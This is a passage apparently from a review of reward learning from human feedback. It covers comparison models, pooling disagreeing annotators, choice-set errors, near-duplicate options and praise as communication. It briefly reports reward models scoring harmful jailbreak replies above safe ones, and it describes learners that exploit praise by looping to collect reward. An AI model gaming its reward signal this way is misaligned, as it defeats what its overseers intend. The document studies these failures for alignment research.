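The system knows the options because it put both clips on the screen, whereas someone who gives a chatbot's reply a thumbs-up may be comparing it with anything. The grounding looks simple too, since each clip stands for the behaviour it shows. The question also gives the person a reward-related reason to answer, which an off switch doesn't.

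But raters can answer wrongly, because they sometimes see only part of what happened and may not take in everything they do see. *Asking Smarter Questions* describes a robot that tells people which features it is unsure about, such as the distance between a coffee mug and a person, and asks them to concentrate on those. In a user study, this advice significantly improved the reward the robot recovered. Some of the gain may come from people noticing what they would otherwise have missed, though an answer about one feature is also easier to interpret.

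The system also can't be sure why people answer as they do. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which annotators changed their answers when they believed their answers would shape a learning system. Some overrode their own judgment to teach the system a norm. Such an answer expresses something the annotator wants, but it may not show which option they would choose for themselves.

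### Judging a clip by where it leads

Even the grounding is less simple than it looks. A clip usually shows a piece of a longer trajectory, and people may judge it partly by what is likely to happen next. Most systems follow Christiano and colleagues in adding up only the rewards of the steps shown. With β set to 1 and logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the Bradley-Terry formula for clips A and B is then

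P(A over B) = logistic(Σ r(A) − Σ r(B))

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available. Let V*(s) be the highest total reward that anyone could still collect from state s onwards. If actions have predictable results, the formulas are

shortfall(A) = V*(start of A) − (Σ r(A) + V*(end of A))

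P(A over B) = logistic(shortfall(B) − shortfall(A))

They call the shortfall regret, and the second formula is the regret model of preference. This regret is a property of the behaviour in the clip, not the reward a system loses by acting on a wrong inference.

The two models make different predictions in ordinary cases. Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and every step has a reward of -1. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows two steps away.

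| Clip | Reward in the clip | Best total from the start | Best total from the end | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The summed-reward formula predicts that people will split evenly. The regret model of preference predicts that 98% will choose the first clip, which is surely closer to the truth.

When both clips start in the same state, V*(start) cancels, and the regret model of preference becomes the usual rule with a different grounding, in which a clip stands for the behaviour it shows followed by the best possible continuation. So the dispute is about the grounding, which had seemed the safest condition.

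Luck can also give a bad decision a good result, as when someone buys a lottery ticket and wins. The full version of the regret model of preference removes the effect of luck by comparing each action's expected total reward with the best expected total available at that moment, so it still treats buying the winning ticket as a bad decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the result, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which one they judge.

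To test the formulas, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

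The researchers scored each formula by the average negative log of the probability it gave to answers not used in fitting. Lower is better, and guessing at even odds scores 0.69. Summed reward scored 0.62, and the regret model of preference scored 0.57. When the researchers held the difference in summed reward fixed, people's answers still depended on how much each clip had improved or worsened the van's prospects.

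This is good evidence that summed reward leaves something out, but neither formula predicts individual answers well. A score of 0.57 means a typical probability of about 57% for the actual answer, compared with 54% for summed reward. The study also used only one task, which involved no randomness, and the participants had learned the reward function beforehand. It therefore shows how people turn a known reward into answers, which is only part of what annotators do.

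The choice of formula also affects what a system can learn. With the summed-reward formula, a system may learn step rewards that are all off by the same unknown constant, because the constant cancels when the clips are equally long. The formula therefore predicts the same answers for rewards of −1 and +1 per step, although a robot would go to its goal under the first and stay away forever under the second to keep collecting reward. The regret model predicts different answers for these rewards, and Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons made according to that model determine which policies are best.

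Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation for why systems built on summed reward still work. If people answer by shortfall and a system fits their answers with the summed-reward formula, it learns each action's advantage instead of its reward. The advantage is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for the others. A robot that maximises exact advantages still behaves optimally, because it gets the highest possible total, zero, only by taking the best action in every state.

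However, learned advantages contain errors. If the learned advantages around a loop of states add up to a positive number, the robot gains by repeating the loop. Advantages also depend on the environment in which people judged the clips. After somebody moves the furniture, the best action in a given spot may change, and the old advantages will be wrong even though the person still wants the same things.

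The two formulas agree if both options start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. Two complete replies to the same prompt nearly meet these conditions. Knox and colleagues show that the usual method of training language models on comparisons can be interpreted using either formula. The dispute therefore matters less for single replies than for video clips or fragments of a long conversation.

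Instead of looking for a better formula, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people answer in the way that a given formula assumes. They wanted to leave people's underlying reward alone and change only how they express it, and they tried three methods:

- Showing participants each clip's summed reward or shortfall brought their answers close to the target formula. This needs the true reward in advance, so it is only a proof of concept.
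- Training participants to follow a formula also worked well in the task they had trained on. In a follow-up, participants had to apply their training in a new domain, and those trained for one of the formulas showed no sign of following it there. The researchers suggest fatigue as a possible reason.
- Changing only the wording of the question helped less reliably, with significant effects for some formulas in some settings.

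These results make it doubtful that either formula is a fixed fact about human psychology. Someone using comparisons that others collected may need to know what question the annotators answered, and what training they had, before interpreting the answers.

### One reward for many people

So far we have assumed one person with one reward function. In practice, a company usually pools the answers of many annotators and fits a single reward to all of them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study the effects of this pooling in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the reward model. The most obvious example is an annotator's identity, but hidden context also includes the criterion the annotator was using and facts the annotator knew that weren't available to the system.

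They prove that fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to such answers ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each option by its average share of the votes against its rivals. The proof assumes unlimited answers, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model free to give each option any score. The reason is fairly simple. At the best fit, an option's predicted wins, added up over all its rivals, equal its actual wins. Options with a higher fitted reward have more predicted wins, so the fitted ranking has to follow the actual totals. (A small penalty on large scores, which keeps the solution finite, doesn't change the ranking.)

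Suppose ten people compare three routes across the living room: straight past the vase, a short detour and a long detour. Six care only about speed, so they rank the path past the vase first, the short detour second and the long detour last. The other four want the vase to be safe. Both detours are safe, so they rank the short detour first, the long detour second and the path past the vase last.

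| Route | Share of votes against each rival | Average share | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the vase | 60% against the short detour, 60% against the long | 60% | 0 |
| Short detour | 40% against the path past the vase, 100% against the long detour | 70% | 0.31 |
| Long detour | 40% against the path past the vase, 0% against the short detour | 20% | −1.24 |

The fitted reward is highest for the short detour, and it predicts that 58% of people prefer that route to the path past the vase, when only 40% do. Without the comparisons that include the long detour, which is nobody's first choice, the fitted reward would have been highest for the path past the vase.

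This might still be the right result. The short detour is a reasonable compromise if the six in a hurry would hardly notice it and the other four care deeply about the vase. For instance, if the six value the three routes at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the four value them at 0, 1 and 0.9, the short detour has an average reward of 0.94 and the path past the vase has 0.6. But all ten people would give the same answers if the six valued the routes at 1, 0.1 and 0, and the four at 0, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages would then be 0.14 and 0.6, and the path past the vase would be much better.

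Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank options by their average reward, even with unlimited data. They also find that the fitted ranking is normally correct if people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option. Ordinary slips may meet this condition, but a disagreement about the vase doesn't, because it affects one route differently from the other two.

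Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the six people in a hurry claim to prefer the long detour to the short one, the short detour's average share falls to 40% and the long detour's rises to 50%, so the path past the vase wins with 60%. An annotator who does this is not reporting which of two routes is better, so the condition about motive fails even though the question was clear. Lying this way would take some knowledge of the system and some coordination. Siththaranjan and colleagues derive the incentive from voting theory but don't show that annotators act on it.

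Siththaranjan and colleagues found effects of hidden context in a real dataset. Anthropic had collected comparisons of chatbot replies, asking for the more helpful reply in one half and the less harmful reply in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, without labeling which criterion applied to each comparison. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The combined model scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25.1% of the prompts, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on helpfulness and 3.7% for the one trained only on harmlessness. However, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful reply to an innocent prompt.

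Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each reply, so that a wide range signals disagreement in the data. Ranking replies by a score near the bottom of the range reduced the combined model's rate to 13.4%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. These figures describe how reward models scored pairs of replies in 2023 and don't measure how often a jailbreak would succeed against a finished chatbot.

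### Discounting biased answers

Some errors are common to most annotators, so recruiting more people doesn't correct them. In one psychology experiment, people read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who was active in social causes as a student. Most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If annotators prefer chatbot replies that make such mistakes, a reward model with a constant β will learn to prefer those replies too.

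Horter and colleagues therefore calculate a separate β for each comparison:

β = logistic(k · (θ − D))

Here D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias, θ is a threshold, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a comparison with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, while one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02 and has almost no influence on the reward model. D depends on both the question and the reply the annotator chose, so an annotator who answers the Linda puzzle correctly keeps nearly full weight.

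Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions with known answers. The smaller has 205 questions on eight biases, including anchoring (giving too much weight to the first piece of information), the gambler's fallacy and the sunk-cost fallacy. The larger has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. For the main tests, they labelled the biased answer as the preferred one three times out of four, trained a reward model on these labels, and used it to fine-tune a language model.

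On the larger set, the fine-tuned model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before fine-tuning and 1.8% after fine-tuning with β fixed at 1. On the smaller set, it improved on the original model by 8.3 percentage points, but with 21 test questions the gain was not statistically significant.

The gains are large, but the biased labels did not come from human annotators. The gains also depended on how well the language model acting as judge could detect each bias. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most one point. When three labels in four are wrong, most of the information about which to trust must come from the judge. The experiment is therefore better evidence about combining a good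 judge with bad comparisons than about learning from comparisons alone.

Real preferences also differ from these questions because they often have no correct answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but defend the method by saying it is limited to biases psychologists have long studied. That defence works well for the Linda puzzle, but less well for a person who wants to finish a project because they have already spent years on it. A judge may call this a sunk-cost error, while the person sees it as loyalty.

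### What a single score can represent

A reward model for language also has to score replies that nobody has compared. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that each reply in a typical dataset appears in just one comparison, whereas a chatbot leaderboard used more than 1.7 million comparisons to rank 130 models. A reward model compensates for this sparse data by relying on a representation, a list of numbers that describes each prompt and reply. Replies with similar representations tend to get similar scores, and replies with identical representations must get the same score.

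Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a richer representation, which would seem to help, also exposes contradictions. Suppose three equal groups of annotators rank three replies as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two thirds of the annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts these shares only if A's reward exceeds B's, B's exceeds C's, and C's exceeds A's, each by log 2, or about 0.69. Those three gaps add up to about 2.08, but they must add up to zero because they lead back to A. No reward function therefore fits the pooled answers, although each group is consistent.

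A crude representation that doesn't distinguish A from C hides this contradiction, but the model must then predict an even split between them when the true split is two to one.

Dong and colleagues measure how much worse a reward model predicts the pooled answers than a perfect predictor would, and prove that this excess loss is the sum of two parts. The embedding loss arises when the representation erases differences between replies. The agreement cost comes from pooled preferences that the representation preserves but the fitted reward fails to match, including cycles that no single reward could match. In tests on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot conversations, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the representation grew. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size.

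If a richer representation keeps every distinction that a cruder one makes, any reward function available to the cruder model is also available to the richer one, so the cruder one can't allow a better fit. In the cycle of three replies, the best a model can do is give them all the same score, whether or not it can tell them apart. The total loss is the same in both cases, but it counts as agreement cost if the model can tell the replies apart and as embedding loss if it can't. A bigger reward model therefore can't remove a disagreement among the people who trained it. The intermediate minimum presumably comes from restrictions on the fitted rewards or from imperfect fitting.

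### When the right ordering is enough

Sun and colleagues respond to doubts about the Bradley-Terry formula by arguing that a reward model is meant to identify good replies, so it only needs to rank them correctly. Any increasing transformation of the true reward gives the same ranking. An ordinary classifier trained to predict which replies win can also recover this ranking, and they found it a workable alternative in more than 12,000 training runs. If they are right, it doesn't much matter whether people's errors follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, as long as people choose the better reply more often than not.

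A chatbot that drafts several replies and sends the one with the highest score needs only the order of the scores, but a system that weighs risks also needs to know how far apart the rewards are. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0, and a risky action has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The risky action is better than the safe one if the prize is worth 11, which makes its expected reward 0.5, and worse if the prize is worth 9, which makes it −0.5. Yet in both cases people who compare the outcomes will rank the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last.

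In principle, we could infer the size of the prize from how often a person chooses the safe result by mistake. With β at 1, that would happen about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize were worth 11, and about once in 8,000 if it were worth 9. No realistic dataset would let us detect that difference among ordinary careless answers.

The sizes of the gaps matter in standard RLHF as well. Training usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original language model, so a larger gap justifies a larger change. The sizes also matter when a system combines comparisons with other signals, because it has to weigh the strength of one preference against another.

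The argument from ordering also assumes that there is a right order. When Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula, they assume that each reply has one true value and that annotators misjudge it by random amounts, with the same distribution for every pair. This may fairly describe people checking which of two summaries is more accurate. But the ten people who disagree about the vase aren't misjudging a shared value, and the order inferred from their answers depends partly on which other routes somebody included.

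## When the system guesses the wrong options

Unlike a comparison, most behaviour doesn't come with a record of the options. Someone who steers a robot across a room, or takes a packet from a shelf, shows what they chose but not what else they could have chosen. The system has to guess the alternatives, and its conclusions depend on that guess. For example, if there was only one route through the room, taking it shows nothing about which routes the person likes.

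In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020), Freedman, Shah and Dragan describe a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheap, dull-looking one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet, so she buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Suppose that the flashy packet is worth 1 to her, going home without peanuts is worth 0, and β is 1. The cheap packet is worth 2 if she wants value for money and 0 if she likes flashy packaging. Her real choice was between the flashy packet and nothing, so she buys it with probability 0.73 under either hypothesis, and the purchase favours neither. But a robot that adds the cheap packet to her options calculates this probability as 0.24 if she wants value for money and 0.58 if she likes flashy packaging.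 Starting from even odds, it becomes 70% confident that she likes flashy packaging. More purchases make the error worse, and after five the robot is 99% confident.

### Smaller, larger and overlapping sets

Freedman and colleagues classify these mistakes by how the system's option set relates to the person's. The system's set can contain only some of the person's options, all of them plus others, or some of them plus others. They also classify the mistakes by whether the person could have chosen the best option in either set. They leave out cases where the person chooses something outside the system's set, because the system can then detect its mistake and fall back on some safe behaviour.

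The researchers tested the classes in four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares, with lava on some squares and a goal in one corner. The true reward combined a bonus for reaching the goal with penalties for lava and for every step. The robot was given the size of the bonus but had to infer the two penalties from one demonstration. For each class, the researchers drew six random pairs of option sets in each grid, for 24 runs per class. A simulated person gave the best demonstration in their own set, and the robot interpreted it once with the person's real set and once with the wrong one.

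Regret in this experiment is how much true reward the robot loses by using the wrong set of options instead of the real one. It can be negative, because a wrong set sometimes leads to better behaviour by luck.

| The system's option set | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the person's | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger than the person's | Yes | −0.04 |
| Overlapping with the person's | Yes | −0.001 |
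| Larger than the person's | No | 0.23 |
| Overlapping with the person's | No | 2.06 |

A smaller set can't contain an option that was unavailable to the person, so there are five classes rather than six. The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong set often made no difference to what the robot did.

The figures of 0.04 and −0.04 have opposite signs because swapping the person's list of options with the list the robot assumes reverses the sign of the regret. If the person has a long list and the robot assumes a short one, the best option is on both, so the person gives the same demonstration after the swap. The robot also draws the same conclusion from each list as before, but the conclusion that counted as correct now counts as the mistake. Regret is the difference between the two results, so its sign flips. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is therefore zero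 if each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse and the person would choose the same thing from either list. The same argument applies to overlapping lists that share the best option, which fits the mean of −0.001.

The mistakes can still do harm. Regret in the two mirror-image classes had a standard deviation of 0.49, so individual runs could go much better or worse than the average. The proof also doesn't apply to the shopper, who would have chosen differently if she had seen the other packet.

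### How a robot can learn the opposite of the truth

The worst results came when the person's set of options and the set the system assumed only partly overlapped, and the best option was not available to the person. Regret reached 24.7 in the worst of these runs. The highest regret was 1.6 when the system's set was larger and the best option was not available to the person, and 1.2 when the sets partly overlapped but both included the best option.

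The mean of 2.06 overstates how bad this class usually is, since one run at 24.7 accounts for half of the total over 24 runs. But this is the only class in which the person's choice can be the worst option in the system's set. When the system's set is larger, it includes everything the person rejected, so it normally contains something worse than the choice. When both sets share the best option, the person chooses it, and nothing in the system's set is better.

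We can add numbers to an example from Freedman and colleagues. Suppose the person can demonstrate only two paths, both poor. One takes 30 steps and crosses 4 squares of lava, and the other takes 20 steps and crosses 6. The person dislikes lava much more than delay, so they demonstrate the first.

Suppose the robot's set contains both of these paths and a third with 12 steps and 4 squares of lava. The person avoided the path with the most lava, so the robot correctly infers that they dislike lava. But they also passed over a shorter path with the same amount of lava as the one they chose, so the robot wrongly infers that they like long walks.

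Suppose instead that the robot's set leaves out the path with 6 squares of lava and includes two good paths that the person couldn't demonstrate. One has 12 steps and 3 squares of lava, and the other has 10 steps and 2 squares. The demonstration is now the longest path in the set and the one with the most lava, so the robot infers that the person likes delay and lava, when the person dislikes both.

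A system could easily end up with such a set. No computer can list every trajectory, so researchers often build the option set with a planner. In one experiment, for instance, Jeon and colleagues computed the best trajectory for each candidate reward and added some noisier ones. A planner's list tends to contain movements too skilled for an ordinary person to produce, and it may lack many of the clumsy movements a person could make.

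Freedman and colleagues used random option sets in their main experiment, but they also tested a more realistic mistake in a fifth grid. People may take the word "goal" to mean the place where the path should end, so the simulated person considered only paths that ended there. The robot's option set contained those paths plus one that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The person's best available path was long and crossed some lava. Because of the one extra path, the robot learned a badly wrong reward from the person's choice, with a regret of 0.67.

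### Too many options or too few

Since a system can't know the person's options exactly, its designers have to decide whether to risk assuming too many or too few. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set, because this makes the worst class less likely. If the assumed set includes the poor options that the person rejected, the person's choice can't rank last in it.

In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) give the opposite advice. In their example, a novice uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The novice wants to keep the cup upright, but the controls are difficult, and the best they can do is spill three quarters of the coffee. If the robot assumes they could have made any movement, it will infer that they wanted to spill coffee, because most movements spill less.

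Jonnavittula and Losey prove their main results for a perfectly rational person. The robot infers that the person's demonstration has at least as much reward as each option on its list, which gives one inequality per option. If the robot lists only options that the person had, every inequality is true, and the true reward is never ruled out. In the worst case, that list contains only the demonstration, and the robot learns nothing. If the robot lists options that the person didn't have, some inequalities may be false, and the robot can become certain of a wrong reward.

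The robot can't wait for the person to reveal their options, because people teaching a task avoid showing its worst versions. Suppose a person can either tilt the cup or turn it over, with rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 5. The chance that they turn it over at least once in 50 demonstrations is only 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey therefore generate alternatives from the demonstrations. They add small random errors to a demonstration, look for a similar movement that needs fewer joystick commands, and look for another in which the commands change less. These movements usually spill more coffee than the person did, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

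They tested this with ten students, who steered a robot arm through three tasks designed so that nobody could demonstrate the right behaviour. In the coffee task, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. The robot came closer to the intended reward with the generated alternatives than when it assumed that the students could make any movement, and the students preferred the result. However, assuming too many options does the most harm in tasks like these, where nobody can demonstrate the right behaviour. The method could fail with a skilled person who wants to pour out half the cup. The clumsier versions of that movement might spill more, and the robot would then infer that the person wanted to spill as little as possible.

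The case for small sets seems stronger. Freedman and colleagues base their advice partly on the mean regret of −0.04 for larger sets that share the best option with the person's set. With 24 runs and a standard deviation of 0.49, that figure is indistinguishable from zero. In their own example of the person who considers only paths to the goal, the robot's set was too large. Adding the person's poor options to the robot's set protects against learning the exact opposite of the truth. Removing the good options that the person never had also protects against this, and it handles the shopper and coffee cup cases as well.

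Freedman and colleagues also report that smaller choice sets tended to make the robot overconfident and larger ones underconfident, while Jonnavittula and Losey prove the reverse. The proof assumes infinite β, so it doesn't strictly contradict the experiment. The experimental result is still surprising, because removing alternatives normally removes evidence.

Several recent papers still fix the option set in advance. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) lists a set for each kind of feedback, and the set for demonstrations is every trajectory. Larian and colleagues (2026) use the same two options for the off switch. Baur and colleagues tested what happens when their system is wrong about how noisy people are or how readily they stop the robot, but did not vary the options.

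### Near-copies of the same option

Even a list of only real options can mislead a system if several of them are nearly the same. In the earlier example of two equally good routes, adding a near-copy of the detour raised the Boltzmann rule's probability of a detour from 1/2 to 2/3. With nine near-identical detours, the probability would be 9/10.

The rule inherits this behaviour from an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Luce's axiom implies that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is available. Each option o then has a fixed positive weight v(o), and

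P(o) = v(o) / Σ v(o′)

where the sum runs over all the available options. Setting v(o) to exp(β · r(o)) gives the Boltzmann rule. The economist Gerard Debreu pointed out the problem with duplicates as early as 1960.

If Luce's axiom were true, it would support using short lists even for people who make mistakes. A system could fix a list of options it was sure the person had, ignore any choice outside the list, and still interpret the remaining choices correctly. It would only learn more slowly. But the axiom is least plausible for movements through space, where every trajectory has countless neighbours that differ from it by a few millimetres.

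Near-copies also distort what a system learns. Suppose again that the path past the vase is worth −2 if the vase matters and 1 if it doesn't, that a detour is worth 0.5 either way, and that β is 1. If the system lists one detour and the person takes it, the probability that the vase matters rises from 0.5 to 0.71. If the system lists nine near-identical detours and the person takes one, the probability rises only to 0.54, because a detour was already likely whether or not the vase matters. If the person goes past the vase, the probability falls to 0.11 with one detour on the list and to 0.06 with nine. So the system learns too little from choices with many near-copies and too much from choices with few.

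Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing each trajectory's weight by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(ξ | r) ∝ exp(β · r(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

Here s(ξ, ξ′) is the similarity of two trajectories. It is largest when they have the same features, such as length and distance from an obstacle, and falls towards zero as their features diverge. Three identical detours together therefore get the same weight as one, and a single path on the other side keeps its probability of 1/2.

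Bobu and colleagues tested the correction by asking 80 people online to choose a route around an obstacle. One group saw equally long routes to the left and right, along with a bad route through the obstacle, included to catch inattentive participants. In this group, 47.5% chose the left. The other group saw the same routes and two more on the right. The Boltzmann rule predicts from the first group's choices that 23% of the second group will go left, while the corrected rule predicts 47.5% again. The actual share was 41%.

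The observed share differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the corrected one. However, only 37 people in the second group passed the attention check, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 57%. The experiment is decent evidence that people treat similar routes partly as one option, but it can't establish that they do so completely. It also used only routes on a screen, where everyone could see all the options.

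When Bobu and colleagues simulated people, each rule recovered the reward better from choices that followed that rule. They also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and one task was to keep the mug away from a laptop. The robot could compare each demonstration only with a random sample of other trajectories, so they repeated the inference with different samples. In the laptop task, the corrected rule gave more consistent results with samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but not with 300 or more. When they combined all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule was more consistent. Neither result shows which rule was more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards. The first does show that the reward a robot infers can depend on which alternatives the computer happened to sample.

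Near-copies can also distort the reward learned from comparisons, even though each question shows both of its options. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, point out that language models write many of the replies in RLHF datasets, and that some are almost the same. Copies would do no harm given enough data from a single annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry formula. But when annotators disagree, the fitted reward ranks each option by its average share of the votes against all its rivals, and copies change that average.

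In the earlier example of ten people, six prefer the path past the vase and four prefer the short detour, while all ten prefer the short detour to the long one. The short detour had the highest average share, at 70%, compared with 60% for the path past the vase. If four near-identical versions replace the short detour, each gets 40% against the path past the vase, 50% against each of the other three versions and 100% against the long detour, for an average of 58%. The path past the vase still gets 60%, so it now has the highest fitted reward, although nobody has changed their mind.

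Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard RLHF does not protect against near-copies. Like the correction for trajectories, their remedy gives less weight to replies that are similar to others in the dataset. In a case study with one prompt and language models as annotators, adding copies changed the standard reward model significantly more than the weighted one. The method's guarantee assumes that similar replies have similar value to every annotator. Whether this holds depends on how the system measures similarity, because inserting the word "not" can reverse a reply's meaning while leaving almost all of its text unchanged.

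### Choosing the kind of feedback

A system that treats a push only as a choice among pushes leaves out the person's other ways to respond, such as the off switch. The meta-choice of Jeon and colleagues brings these back in. The probability that the person picks a particular kind of feedback is

P(kind i | r) = exp(β₀ · Eᵢ) / Σ exp(β₀ · Eⱼ)

where Eᵢ is the average reward of the behaviour that results if the person uses kind i. The parameter β₀ sets how carefully the person chooses between kinds. The system multiplies this probability by the usual probability of the signal within its kind.

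Suppose a person pushes the robot off the path past the vase and onto a detour. Perhaps they want the robot to finish its errand safely, so the detour is worth 1, stopping 0 and the path −1. Or perhaps they want the robot to stay still, so stopping is worth 1, the detour 0 and the path −2. The detour beats the path by 2 in both cases. If the system considers only pushing the robot or leaving it alone, the push has a probability of 0.88 under both hypotheses, so it gives no information about which is right.

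If an off switch is now within reach, and β and β₀ are both 1, the average reward for a person who wants the errand done is 0.76 with pushes and −0.27 with the switch, so they choose to push with probability 0.74. For a person who wants the robot to keep still, the averages are −0.24 and 0.86, so they choose to push with probability 0.25. A push therefore raises the system's probability that the person wants the errand done from 50% to 75%, because the person could have stopped the robot and didn't.

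Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding lava. A person could either correct the robot or switch it off. In one layout every possible correction led through lava, so the person's best choice was to switch the robot off. A robot that took the unused corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout the best choice was a correction, and the unused switch was evidence that reaching the goal mattered. In both cases this robot had lower regret in new environments than one that ignored the meta-choice between correcting and switching off, and its advantage grew with β₀.

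Jeon and colleagues also tested what happens when the robot has the wrong β₀, averaging over 50 random reward functions. If the simulated person chose between kinds of feedback at least moderately well, the robot's exact value of β₀ made little difference to its beliefs. But if the person chose at random, a robot that assumed otherwise ended up with badly distorted beliefs and high regret. They conclude that it is safer to drop this assumption for people who are poor at choosing between kinds of feedback.

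The off switch can cause the same error as the cheap packet of peanuts. In the example above, a person who has forgotten about the switch will push the robot whether or not they want the errand done, so the probability that they want it done should stay at 50%. A system that treats the switch as an option they considered raises it to 75% after one push and more than 99% after five. Someone may also push the robot because the switch is across the room. Jeon and colleagues note that the model could include the effort of giving each kind of feedback, but only if the system has that information. All of their tests of the meta-choice used simulated people, so the tests don't show how often real users weigh a push against the switch.

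## Ambiguous signals: praise, stopping, silence and traces

A push on a robot's arm shows which way the person wanted the arm to go. Praise, a press of the off switch, silence and a tidy room show much less. Even a system that knew all the person's options would have to guess what such a signal stands for, and whether the person gave it because of the reward.

### Praise as pay and praise as a sign

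The most literal way to learn from praise is to treat it as the reward itself. Praise counts as a positive number and scolding as a negative one, and the learner looks for the behaviour with the highest total. This works only if the behaviour that earns the most praise is the behaviour the person wants.

Suppose an owner is teaching a dog to walk along a garden path to the house. Three steps lead along the path, and the fourth enters the house and ends the lesson. The owner gives 0.5 for each step along the path and 1 for entering, and ignores steps backwards. A dog that walks straight in earns 2.5. A dog that walks to the door, steps back and forth three times and then goes in earns 4. If the lesson has no time limit, a dog that only wants praise may never go in. The owner can prevent this by scolding each backward step at least as much as they praise a forward one, because then stepping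 back and forth earns the dog nothing.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether people take this precaution in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). They used a three-by-three grid with a path along two sides and a flower garden in the remaining corner. In the first experiment, each participant watched 24 virtual dogs make one move each, and responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. Participants also judged whether a dog would like certain mixtures of reward and punishment, such as two scoldings followed by two words of praise.

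Of 39 participants, 36 gave feedback containing at least one loop that would give a dog a net positive reward, by their own account of what dogs like. One six-step loop went most of the way along the path, cut back through the garden and returned to the start. On average it earned a dog 1.20, because the praise for walking on the path outweighed the punishment for trampling the flowers. The result was nearly the same when the scale offered only physical rewards and punishments (36 of 40 participants) or only words (35 of 40).

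These participants never saw a dog exploit their feedback, so Ho and colleagues ran three further experiments, with 180 people in each, in which the learner responded to the feedback. Some learners maximised the feedback. Others treated it as a sign of whether the last action was correct, and used Bayes' rule to work out which behaviour the person was trying to teach. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but were much better at getting the second kind into the house. Learners of the first kind tended to walk up and down the path collecting praise.

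In simulations, all the learners that maximised feedback could learn the task from a teacher who punished backward steps and saved the large reward for the house. Human teachers, however, did not reduce their praise when a learner exploited it, and in one experiment they gave more praise to the learners that were best at planning. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old boy instead of a dog.

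This is strong evidence against the literal reading, at least for people teaching simulated pupils online, but weaker evidence for any particular alternative. When Ho and colleagues grouped participants in the first experiment by feedback pattern, 15 had praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 had praised any move onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction. Praise meant "that was the right step" for the first group and something like "you may walk here" for the second, so a learner that interprets all praise in one of these ways will misinterpret the other group's.

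People seem to interpret punishment as a message too. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one, as long as it communicates a message.

### Better than what?

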